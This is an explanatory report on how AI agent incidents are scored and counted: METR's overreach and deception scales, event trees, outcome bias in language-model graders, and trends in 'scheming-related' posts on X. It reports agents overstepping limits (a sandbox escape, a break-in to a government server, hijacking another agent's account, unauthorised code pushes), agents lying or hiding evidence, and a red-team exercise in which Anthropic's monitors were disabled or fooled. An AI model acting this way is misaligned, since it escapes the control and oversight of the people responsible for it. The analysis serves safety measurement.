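METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has developed a way to score agents' misconduct specifically. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) covers 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Each case gets an overreach score for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and a deception score for what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as an example of overreach, and lying to users or erasing evidence as examples of deception.

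Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Within each tier, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranks incidents for overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and for deception by how hard the behavior would have been to discover reliably. The model's reliability as a grader needs to be checked separately.

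Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

That conclusion depends on whether companies use such monitoring and whether it works. A METR researcher tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents by playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would almost certainly have been caught if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. Those notes are comparable to a model's written reasoning, which monitors can read. METR found that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks.

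The 44 cases are not a representative sample. METR picked 18 of them as the most interesting from its own tests, which produced more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

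On METR's scales, which do not measure harm, an agent that lies about a test result may score higher than one that carelessly deletes a company's records, because the lie is harder to detect. The scales are therefore useful for threat models in which an agent works against the people in charge of it, but poor for estimating how much data a company might lose. The architects' agent would score low on both scales, since it was tidying the drive as asked and reported what it had done. The Medicare agent's overreach was more serious, because it broke into a government server while researching spending. Judging whether it also deceived anyone would require its transcript.

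| Method | What it measures | What the assessor needs | Main difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear precursor analysis | Chance of severe harm, given what happened | A risk model of the system | Few companies have such a model |
| Aviation event risk classification | Severity of the most credible accident, and strength of the remaining barriers | A list of barriers and people who know how well they work | The designers meant it only for aviation |
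| METR's scales | How far the agent overreached and how hard it tried to hide this | A detailed record of the agent's actions | They leave out harm caused by carelessness |

### An event tree for a deleted database

A small event tree starts from an event that happened and branches at each point where things could have gone differently. It combines the conditional probability used in the nuclear method with the named barriers used in the aviation method.

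Suppose that an agent has deleted a company's live database. All the probabilities and costs that follow are invented for illustration. The chance that recovery fails is 0.3. If it does fail, the chance that the data is irreplaceable, meaning that the company cannot rebuild it from invoices, emails or other records, is 0.5. The chance of permanent loss is then:

P(permanent loss | deletion) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

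| What follows the deletion | Probability | Cost to the company | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery works | 0.70 | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Recovery fails, but staff can rebuild the data | 0.15 | $60,000 | $9,000 |
| Recovery fails and the data is irreplaceable | 0.15 | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | 1.00 | | $72,500 |

The tree puts the expected cost of a deletion like this one at $72,500, whether or not the data is recovered. If recovery works, a report based on actual harm would record the $5,000 the company lost. The expected cost is more than fourteen times that amount, and most of it comes from a branch that did not happen. If the data is lost for good, the report would record $400,000, which overstates the usual cost of such a deletion.

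The second probability must measure how often data is irreplaceable among companies whose recovery has failed. These companies may keep poor records in general, so using the figure for all companies could underestimate the chance of permanent loss.

The 0.3 should come from test restores or an independent estimate, not from how the incident ended. It should also account for every barrier that existed, including those the agent didn't know about, such as the hosting company's off-site copies in the PocketOS case. The tree covers the whole system, not only the agent's decision, so the same deletion can reasonably get a bad grade for the decision and a low potential severity.

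Ranges are better than single figures. If the chance of failed recovery is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the chance that the data is irreplaceable is between 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of permanent loss is between 0.03 and 0.35. That range is wide, but it still rules out both "the data was never in danger" and "the company was almost certain to lose everything".

The tree also shows what to fix. A separate backup that reduced the chance of failed recovery from 0.3 to 0.02 would lower the chance of permanent loss from 15% to 1%. A better agent would make deletions rarer but would not change the numbers in this tree, which starts after the deletion.

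### Limits on imagination

Anyone can imagine a way for a mishap to end in catastrophe. After the agent deletes the architects' surveys, a builder could rely on memory instead, someone could remove a load-bearing wall, and a building could collapse. If that possibility made the deletion a near miss for a fatal accident, almost everything would be a near miss and the term would be useless.

The remedy is to name each barrier and state the probability that it fails. For the collapse, the architects might estimate:

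- a 5% chance that no usable backup exists
- a 1% chance that, with the surveys gone, someone works from memory instead of measuring again
- a 2% chance that both the structural engineer and the building inspector miss the mistake
- a 10% chance that the mistake brings down the building

Multiplying these estimates gives one in a million. Even if a collapse cost $10 million, it would add only $10 to the expected cost of the deletion. Measuring the buildings again might cost $30,000, and a 5% chance of that adds $1,500. The architects should therefore score the deletion mainly by the cost of repeating the surveys. Anyone who thinks the collapse deserves more weight has to say which estimate is too low.

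Each tree should also cover only the setting where the event happened. "The same agent could have deleted a hospital's records" is a claim about a different deployment, with different permissions and backups. It may be true and important, but it needs its own tree, starting with the chance that a hospital gives such an agent permission to delete records. The same applies to Albanese's remark about more serious implications in other areas.

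A disciplined method screens out most imagined disasters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC's programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 (0.42%) exceeded the threshold of one in a million, and 26 exceeded one in 1,000.

Stated probabilities can also make an event look safer than it was, often because people multiply them as if they were independent. If an agent has to get past a permission limit, a confirmation prompt and a backup, and each fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail seems to be one in 1,000. But a single access token might let the agent change its own permissions, skip the prompt and delete the backup. If one such token accounts for all the failures, the chance is actually one in ten.

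Agents can also try again elsewhere, as the Medicare agent did when it failed to get data from one public body and turned to another. If an agent had a 10% chance of getting into each of ten websites, independently of the others, its chance of getting into at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tree that covers only the first website would miss most of that risk. For an agent that looks for ways round obstacles, the assessor should estimate how many attempts it is likely to make.

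Even rough numbers make disagreements easier to settle. If one analyst puts the chance of failed recovery at 30% and another at 5%, their estimates of permanent loss will be 15% and 2.5%. They can then run twenty test restores, in which the first analyst would expect about six failures and the second about one.

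## Using language models to grade incident reports

Few organisations have time to grade every transcript by hand or draw an event tree for every mishap, so trackers that handle many reports have language models do much of the scoring. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads reports from the AI Incident Database and rates, among other things, how severe the harm was. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to score posts on X for evidence of scheming, which means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users do not share.

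Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up outcome bias from it. The trackers' own evaluations measured how closely a model's scores match those of human reviewers, not whether the model has this bias.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London chose 52 posts for their evaluation, some with signs of scheming and some without. Two expert reviewers scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. Nine models then each scored every post three times.

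The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Kappa compares the graders' average squared difference with the one you would get by pairing one grader's scores with the other's at random. Because the differences are squared, a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. If the graders' average squared difference is 1.8 and random pairing would give 6, kappa is 1 − 1.8/6 = 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse.

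The two reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70. Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, the highest of the nine models. The consensus was usually the average of the two reviewers' scores. Averaging removes some of each person's quirks, which makes the consensus easier to match than either reviewer alone, so the higher figure does not show that the model was better than a reviewer. The researchers also chose the best model using the same 52 posts, which probably inflates its score a little.

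The MIT pilot was smaller, with two reviewers, eight models and ten incidents. The reviewers' kappa was 0.56 for an incident's risk level under the EU AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of harm. Several models did at least as well on severity, but 0.31 is a low standard to match. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' consensus less than chance would predict. MIT then added five clarifications to the prompt, and Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five of the tracker's classifications. The team had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so it plans to check them on others.

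Some models' ratings also vary between runs. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

None of these figures can reveal a bias that people and models share. Suppose that both reviewers give a careless deletion 6 points if the files are lost and 4 if someone restores them. A model with the same bias agrees with them perfectly, while a model that gives every such deletion 5 points, because the agent did the same thing each time, disagrees on every case and gets a lower kappa. A tracker that picks its grader by agreement would choose the biased model. Consistency across runs doesn't rule out bias either, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

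The prompt that Shaffer Shane and colleagues used includes some protection against outcome bias. It has separate scores for scheming and harm, and includes the instruction "Score the behaviour, not the reaction" for cases where a user sounds alarmed. The harm score covers only consequences that occurred, so a near miss should get a low one. But the model gives both scores in a single answer after reading the whole post, so the harm could still affect the scheming score. Neither evaluation tested whether changing an incident's ending would change the scores.

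### Hindsight bias in language models

Early evidence suggested that models had more hindsight bias than people. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight psychology studies on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that in the study on hindsight and legal responsibility, the effects were much larger in the models than in people.

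Across the eight studies, the models tended to exaggerate human effects, partly because their answers varied less than people's. Lower variation makes Cohen's *d* larger even when the difference between the averages stays the same.

Those models are now about three years old, and newer ones did better in a test reported in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). The test used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate session, it learned that the outcome had happened, and had to ignore this and estimate the probability from the situation alone.

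The second estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were slightly lower than their first, whereas hindsight bias would have raised them. The models may have overcorrected, but the study does not identify the cause.

The instruction to set the outcome aside lowered Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.93 percentage points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its high setting, by 0.85 points. Both differences are below the five points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. A tracker could easily add such an instruction.

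Other recent evidence is less reassuring. Nakayashiki and Jhang both cite a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models changed their clinical judgments when they could see how a patient's case later developed.

Estimating the odds of an event also differs from rating a decision, and there is less evidence about outcome bias itself. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, but the eight did not include outcome or hindsight bias.

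### Lessons from bad luck

Nakayashiki's own experiment comes closer to testing outcome bias, although it examines how agents learn from outcomes, not how they grade incidents. Some agents write themselves a lesson after each job and read it before the next one. If a good decision fails by chance, the lesson may lead the agent to stop making good decisions.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. For each task, an agent could use either of two tools that cost the same. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. The log covered so many runs that one more success or failure could not change which tool had the higher success rate.

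1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and set the result to either a success or a passing error.
2. A model read the run and wrote a lesson from it.
3. A new session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one note, which was either that lesson or something else, such as an irrelevant fact.
4. The new session chose a tool for the next run.

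After the better tool failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when given the lesson written from that failure. When given an irrelevant note instead, they did so in 0.4% of runs, even though they saw the same log and knew about the failure. The failure alone therefore had little effect. When the lesson followed a reported success, the rate was 0.2%.

Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the writing instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the instructions were to think about why the run had failed and how to prevent that, which assumes that the agent did something wrong.

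Some switches to the worse tool may not have been mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect there was only 4.2 percentage points. The effect was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably have taken a recent failure as a sign that the tool was currently broken.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool, whether given the irrelevant note or the lesson from the failure. One of Opus 5.5's lessons described a single failure as "expected variance". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The table shows how often the other six chose the worse tool after the better one had failed. Its last two columns are for lessons written under instructions meant to reduce the problem.

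| Model | Lesson from the failure | Irrelevant note | Lesson, after an instruction to judge the decision | Lesson, after a neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
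| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Under the instruction to judge the decision, the model had to assess whether the agent's choice was sound given what was known before the outcome. This instruction solved the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash, barely helped Kimi K3 and did not help Mistral Large 4. The neutral instruction had the same wording after successes and failures, and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change. It worked better on average, but it did not help Mistral Large 4 either.

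Telling a grader to ignore the outcome therefore may not work. The wording of the rest of the prompt may matter too. "What did the agent do wrong?" assumes a fault, much like the instructions Nakayashiki used after failures. A question that avoids this assumption is "Was the decision sound, given what the agent could have known?" Nakayashiki tested these remedies only on failures that carried no information about the tool, so the remedies might also make a model ignore a tool that really has broken.

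### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

A grader that relies on results will also miss careless decisions that happened to turn out well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related bias called "fallacy oversight", in which a model ignores errors in an argument's steps and considers only whether the final result is correct.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, studied this problem with a simulated customer support desk. The agent had to follow a written procedure, which included steps such as confirming that a customer was eligible before paying a refund. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, each by inserting a single fault into a correct run. In 200 of these, the final reply to the customer stayed exactly the same. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without the required check.

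The grader was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model. When it read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, because the request and reply were identical in both versions.

When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones, a difference of 100 percentage points. In a later test, it read every step but was told to judge only the reply, and it flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the correct versions.

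However, even when the model checked the agent's steps, it missed most of the invented promises in the agent's replies. In 50 other runs, the agent followed the procedure but ended with one of four invented promises, such as claiming to have cancelled a subscription that no record mentioned. The model flagged all eight runs with one of these promises, an apology with a voucher, but only one of the 42 runs with the other three.

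A stronger model would probably catch more of the invented promises, but no model can detect a fault that is missing from its input. A screenshot posted on X may show only an agent's last few messages. A grader may be able to tell from these that the architects' surveys are gone, but not whether the agent looked for a snapshot first.

The story that comes with a record can also mislead a grader. *Trajectory-judge* does not test this, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example. A model that could inspect the result of an agent's database migration gave the run a score of 0.99. When the prompt included a false warning attributed to an expert, the score fell to 0.70, even though the model had confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. A founder's angry caption above a screenshot might have a similar effect.

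### The swapped-ending test

Anyone with access to a grader can measure its outcome bias by giving it transcripts in which the agent's actions are the same and only the ending differs. Mohammadi's design is a useful model because it compares each faulty run with one that is identical except for the fault.

1. Take several incidents with full transcripts, and cut each one off just before the result became known.
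2. Write a harmful and a harmless ending for each. They should differ only by chance, such as whether a backup happened to work.
3. Submit each transcript with the harmful ending, with the harmless ending and with no ending. Use a new session each time, so that the grader cannot compare the versions.
4. Repeat each version several times and average the scores, because the same text can get different scores on different runs.
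5. Subtract the score with the harmless ending from the score with the harmful one.

The table shows invented results for a grader that rates, from 0 to 10, how careless an agent's decision was. Each score is the average of five runs, so the whole test takes 60 runs.

| What the agent did | Harmful ending | Harmless ending | No ending | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a folder without opening it | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
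| Sent a contract to the wrong client | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Restarted a payment server after checking that it was idle | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Deleted a folder after confirming last night's snapshot | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Average | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 2.0 |

This grader adds an average of two points when the outcome is bad, while an unbiased grader's average shift would be close to zero. With only four incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 1.1 to 2.9, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the bias uncertain.

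This grader's bias comes mainly from judging agents more harshly when bad luck leads to harm. Harmful endings raise the score by an average of 1.75 points over the score without an ending, while harmless ones lower it by only 0.25.

A two-point shift can put incidents in the wrong order. When the reports leave out the outcome, sending the contract to the wrong client scores 5.2 and restarting the server scores 3.4. But if a power cut during the restart stops payments for a day and the client deletes the contract unread, the restart scores 5.6 and the contract 5.0. A tracker that sorts incidents by this score would list the more careful agent's incident above the more careless agent's.

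The test must also check that the grader responds to the decision at all. A grader that gives every incident 5 points has no outcome bias but is useless. Mohammadi found a model that was almost this uniform, flagging 397 of 400 runs, including every correct one. The two folder deletions allow this check because in one of them the agent confirmed that a snapshot existed. Without an ending, they score 6.6 and 1.8, a difference of 4.8 points. This grader therefore responds more to what the agent did than to how the incident ended, but not by as much as it should.

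Some scores should change with the ending. A harm score, such as the one Shaffer Shane and colleagues ask for, should be higher when files are lost. The carelessness score can also reasonably change if the ending reveals something about the agent's work, which is why the endings in the table depend on chance events such as a power cut.

Famous incidents are poor material for this test. A model may know from its training data that PocketOS recovered its database, even if the transcript leaves out the ending. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models often drew on later events even when a prompt told them to reason as if at an earlier date. Unpublished transcripts are safer. Changing the names and details of a published incident may help, but a model could still recognise it.

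If a grader fails the test, the simplest remedy is to remove the ending from the report before the grader scores the decision, then ask for the harm score in a separate session with the full report. This works only when the tracker has a transcript from which the ending can be removed. A post that begins "AI deleted my company" reveals the outcome immediately, so someone would first have to extract the agent's actions from it. Subtracting two points from every harmful incident would work poorly, because even in this small example the shift ranges from 1.2 to 2.4 points.

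## Counting incidents from public posts and news

A tracker can use a language model to score hundreds of thousands of reports cheaply, then count the ones that pass. This count doesn't necessarily measure how often agents misbehave. The main example is Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of posts on X, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It found 698 incidents in five months and a nearly fivefold rise in the monthly number.

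### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and used either a word connected with scheming or an expression of alarm. The word lists were broad, including "plan", "problem" and "wtf" as well as "delete", "lie" and "rogue". The researchers required an image or link so they could see the session itself, since people usually share sessions with agents as screenshots.

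| Stage | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Keyword search on X | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 scored each post from 0 to 9, and posts with 5 or more stayed | 895 posts |
| Removing duplicates | Software and a manual check merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

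The researchers prompted the model to keep borderline posts during screening, but the scoring instructions were stricter. They told Opus 4.6 to choose the lower score when uncertain, assume a mundane error when in doubt, and penalise jokes, advertising, complaints about political bias and cases where the user had provoked the behaviour. They also excluded incidents that happened in experiments.

Fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so even a small error rate would matter. If Opus 4.6 wrongly passed one in every thousand irrelevant posts, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes. The model's scores agreed well with those of human reviewers on 52 posts, but that is too few to detect such a rare error. But these mistakes probably do not explain the rise in incidents, because they should grow roughly in line with the number of screened posts, which grew much more slowly.

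### What "scheming-related" covers

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify. Another 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

To score 5, a post must include a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than a mundane one. Posts with this score also have at least one weakness: partial evidence, fairly minor behaviour, or some doubt about their credibility. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored 5. With a threshold of 6, the study would have found 182 incidents, and with 7, only 30.

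The study's category of "scheming-related" behaviour is also wider than scheming, because it requires either misalignment or covertness rather than both. In one example, an agent whose operator had revoked its access took over another agent's Discord account. In another, a coding agent sent code to a live repository without the permission its instructions required. The first looks much more like an attempt to evade control than the second.

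The architects' agent would probably score low, since it was doing its assigned job and reported the deletion honestly. But the study counts the Meta researcher's email agent, whose memory system had dropped her instruction.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is blurred, and that poor comprehension could explain the more harmful cases in their data, such as deleted databases. They also advise extra caution where the main evidence is the model's written reasoning.

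### Duplicates and viral stories

To avoid counting one event more than once, the researchers first grouped posts with similar wording, which left 809 groups. They then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their texts were at least slightly similar, which reduced the total to 690. Finally, they inspected every group of three or more posts, including 14 viral stories, and their corrections raised the total to 698.

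The Meta researcher's viral case accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, but the study counts it as one incident. The inspection separated six posts about Claude deleting data that the software had merged, even though they came from different users and described different events.

The count still includes some duplicates. Five posts about Replit count as five incidents, although one is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents and two are later reports of events already on the list. The earliest of the five, from October 2025, describes the loss of more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze. That appears to be the Replit deletion of July 2025, three months before the study period began. The study dates an incident by when somebody posted about it. A handful of such errors barely affects the total of 698, and the software may also have made the opposite error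 by merging separate events in groups too small for anyone to check.

Removing duplicates also doesn't correct for the separate reports that a viral story prompts. Someone who reads about the Meta researcher's inbox may remember something odd their own agent did and post a screenshot. That is a different incident and belongs in the count, but the person might never have posted it without the publicity.

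### The rise from 65 to 319

The study compares the first 32 days with the last 32. Incidents rose from 2.0 to 10.0 a day, far more than chance would produce. The researchers also measured how much discussion of AI grew over the same period.

| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
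| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents grew by about 47% a month across all 152 days. The share of screened posts that became incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, whereas more talk about AI misbehaving would by itself account for only about a 1.7-fold increase in incidents. The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, although their adjusted figure implies growth of only about 27% a month.

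This answers the simplest objection well, but the number of screened posts is a poor stand-in for the amount of agent use, because many of those posts are about chatbots or are jokes. Suppose 1% of screened posts about agents are counted as incidents, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The first month would have 65 incidents if 12% of its posts were about agents, and the last month would have 318 if 55% were. The count would rise even though agents were no more likely to misbehave and each kind of post was as likely as before to be counted. The share of posts about agents may not have grown that much, but a smaller increase could still explain part of the rise.

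The researchers list more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report and changes in the models' propensities as possible explanations, but do not claim to have found the cause. They say their method cannot reliably track propensity over time.

### OpenClaw and the critics

Summify's *Can AI “Scheme”?*, a summary of a video criticizing the study, attributes the rise mainly to posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own device and connects to their messaging apps. OpenClaw's first code appeared in November 2025, as Willison (2026) notes, and the study gives the same month. The video dates the launch to January 2026, which is about when the agent became popular. An entry dated 30 January in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), describes a rapid rise in popularity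 and more than 1,800 exposed installations that leaked sensitive data.

The timing is consistent with the criticism. Subtracting the first and last months from the total leaves 314 incidents in the 88 days between them, or 3.6 a day. The daily rate rose from 2.0 in the first month to 3.6 in the middle period and 10.0 in the last month, so most of the increase came at the end. But new models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, also came out in February, so the timing alone cannot establish the cause.

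A count by product would show OpenClaw's share of the incidents. If incidents with all other agents had grown 1.7 times, in line with the screened posts, there would have been about 111 of them in the last month, and OpenClaw would have to account for the other 208, or 65% of the total. The study's examples include OpenClaw cases and many with Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the researchers chose them to illustrate different behaviours, so they are little help in estimating OpenClaw's share.

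Even if the critics are right about OpenClaw, more people may really have suffered mishaps because they had given existing models access to their email and accounts with little supervision. In a threat model, that would be a change in access and safeguards, which calls for different remedies than a change in how the models tend to behave.

The video also argues that language models guess the next word and so finish stories rather than plan. This is an objection to the word "scheming", and it doesn't affect the count of incidents such as agents emptying inboxes.

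*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which predates the study, makes a more careful version of the objection. It compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the paper and partly answer it, because their incidents come from ordinary use rather than contrived tests. However, a screenshot is still an anecdote, and collecting 698 of them systematically does not show what any of the agents was trying to do.

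A screenshot also doesn't always show who was responsible. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild*, by three researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, describes how screenshots from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, flooded social media and led some people to talk of an AI takeover. Evidence then emerged that humans had orchestrated some of the activity. The study's scoring prompt penalises staged and promotional material, but the researchers accept that some fakes may have got through.

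### How reports can rise 4.9 times when agents have not changed

The number of incidents in a count like this depends on three quantities:

reports = agent sessions × failure rate × share of failures that people post

The last term covers several steps. A user has to notice the failure, think it is worth mentioning, have an account on X, be free to share a screenshot, and include enough of the session to convince the grader.

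Suppose people run a million agent sessions in the first month and one in 1,000 goes wrong in a way that would qualify as an incident. If people post 6.5% of those 1,000 failures, the count is 65. Five months later, people run three million sessions in a month. The failure rate is the same, so there are 3,000 failures. But users are now 1.63 times as willing to post, so they share 10.6% of the failures, and the count is 318. The count is about 4.9 times as high because there are three times as many failures and each is 1.63 times as likely to be posted.

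These figures are invented, and others would fit equally well. The table shows how much the failure rate would have to change, under different assumptions, to produce the same 4.9-fold rise.

| Growth in agent use | Growth in the share of failures posted | Required change in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as high |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | About twice as high |
| 3 times | None | 1.63 times as high |
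| 3 times | 1.63 times | None |
| 5 times | 1.5 times | About a third lower |

In the last row, agents become more reliable while reports of their failures grow nearly fivefold. The study's data are consistent with every row.

Incident counts from public posts show the wrong trend when the percentage of failures that users post changes over time. If users always posted exactly 5% of failures, the count would be far too low, but its trend would be right.

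### The July 2026 figures

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs the count as a continuing project, the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Software developers posted most of them. An anonymous digest, Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives 306 incidents for July, up 93.67% from June, and 1,664 for the year so far. These figures are consistent with the rounded ones and imply 158 incidents in June.

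June may have been an unusually quiet month. If all 1,664 incidents date from January to July, January through May averaged 240 incidents a month, and much of the "doubling" could be a return to normal.

July's daily rate was also about the same as the rate at the end of the original study. There were 319 incidents in the study's last 32 days, or 10.0 a day, and 306 in July, or 9.9 a day. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, July would have had roughly 2,000. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) could still be correct for calendar months, since the study's last period ran from 9 February to 12 March. But the figures don't show an overall increase since then.

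A flat count depends on the same three quantities as a rising one, so it does not show that agents had stopped getting worse or had improved. People may have used agents more but lost interest in posting about familiar failures, and the Observatory may have changed its search terms or its grader.

The Observatory also reports that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe deception or misalignment, though most have caused no significant harm. This shift is harder to explain by wider use alone, but it could also occur if people stopped posting minor cases.

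### What the press made of the numbers

The study counted "scheming-related incidents" in posts on X, but several retellings presented the number of reports as a measure of misbehavior itself. The Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says*, reported "nearly 700 real-world cases of AI scheming" and a "five-fold rise in misbehavior". Common Dreams wrote that chatbots are "increasingly going rogue", and Claw Times wrote that agents are scheming and deleting files "at a rate five times higher than six months ago".

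The last change is the most misleading, because calculating a rate requires the number of occasions on which agents could have misbehaved, which the study doesn't have. Dropping "-related" also matters, because it makes cases with one element of scheming sound as if they had both.

The researchers' own labels may have contributed. The study defines loss of control as an AI system operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Yet the Observatory counts any case with clear evidence of scheming-related behaviour as a "loss-of-control incident". One example is an OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia. Eastern Eye reported that this got the agent's user a place, but the agent's message, as quoted by Willison, mentions only a move from fourth to third on the list.

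The drift can then enter another database. The OECD monitor's entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) logs the news about the July figures as a single "AI Incident". The AI-generated explanation for that label cites "injury to persons via cyberattacks", although the Observatory had stressed that most of its incidents did little harm. Despite its headline, The News International included both that point and the researchers' warning that posts on X give only a partial picture.

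### Collections built from news

Databases that rely on news reports have a different bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that journalists favour stories that are novel, emotional, or involve serious and measurable harm. An agent that quietly faked a test result is unlikely to make the news unless the consequences were bad. Outcome bias therefore affects which cases a news-based database includes, before anyone grades them. The researchers found that the AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X.

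The AI Incident Database also covers much more than agents. Its round-up for May to July 2026 lists 148 new entries, including disputes over algorithmic pricing, layoffs and the scoring of job applicants. A later entry on its front page is about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. A rise in the total could come entirely from cases like these.

The database added the first of the 148 entries at least six weeks after the event it describes, which happened on 18 March 2026. Because entries arrive late, a chart by incident date will undercount the most recent months. A chart by entry date can show a false surge when editors work through a backlog.

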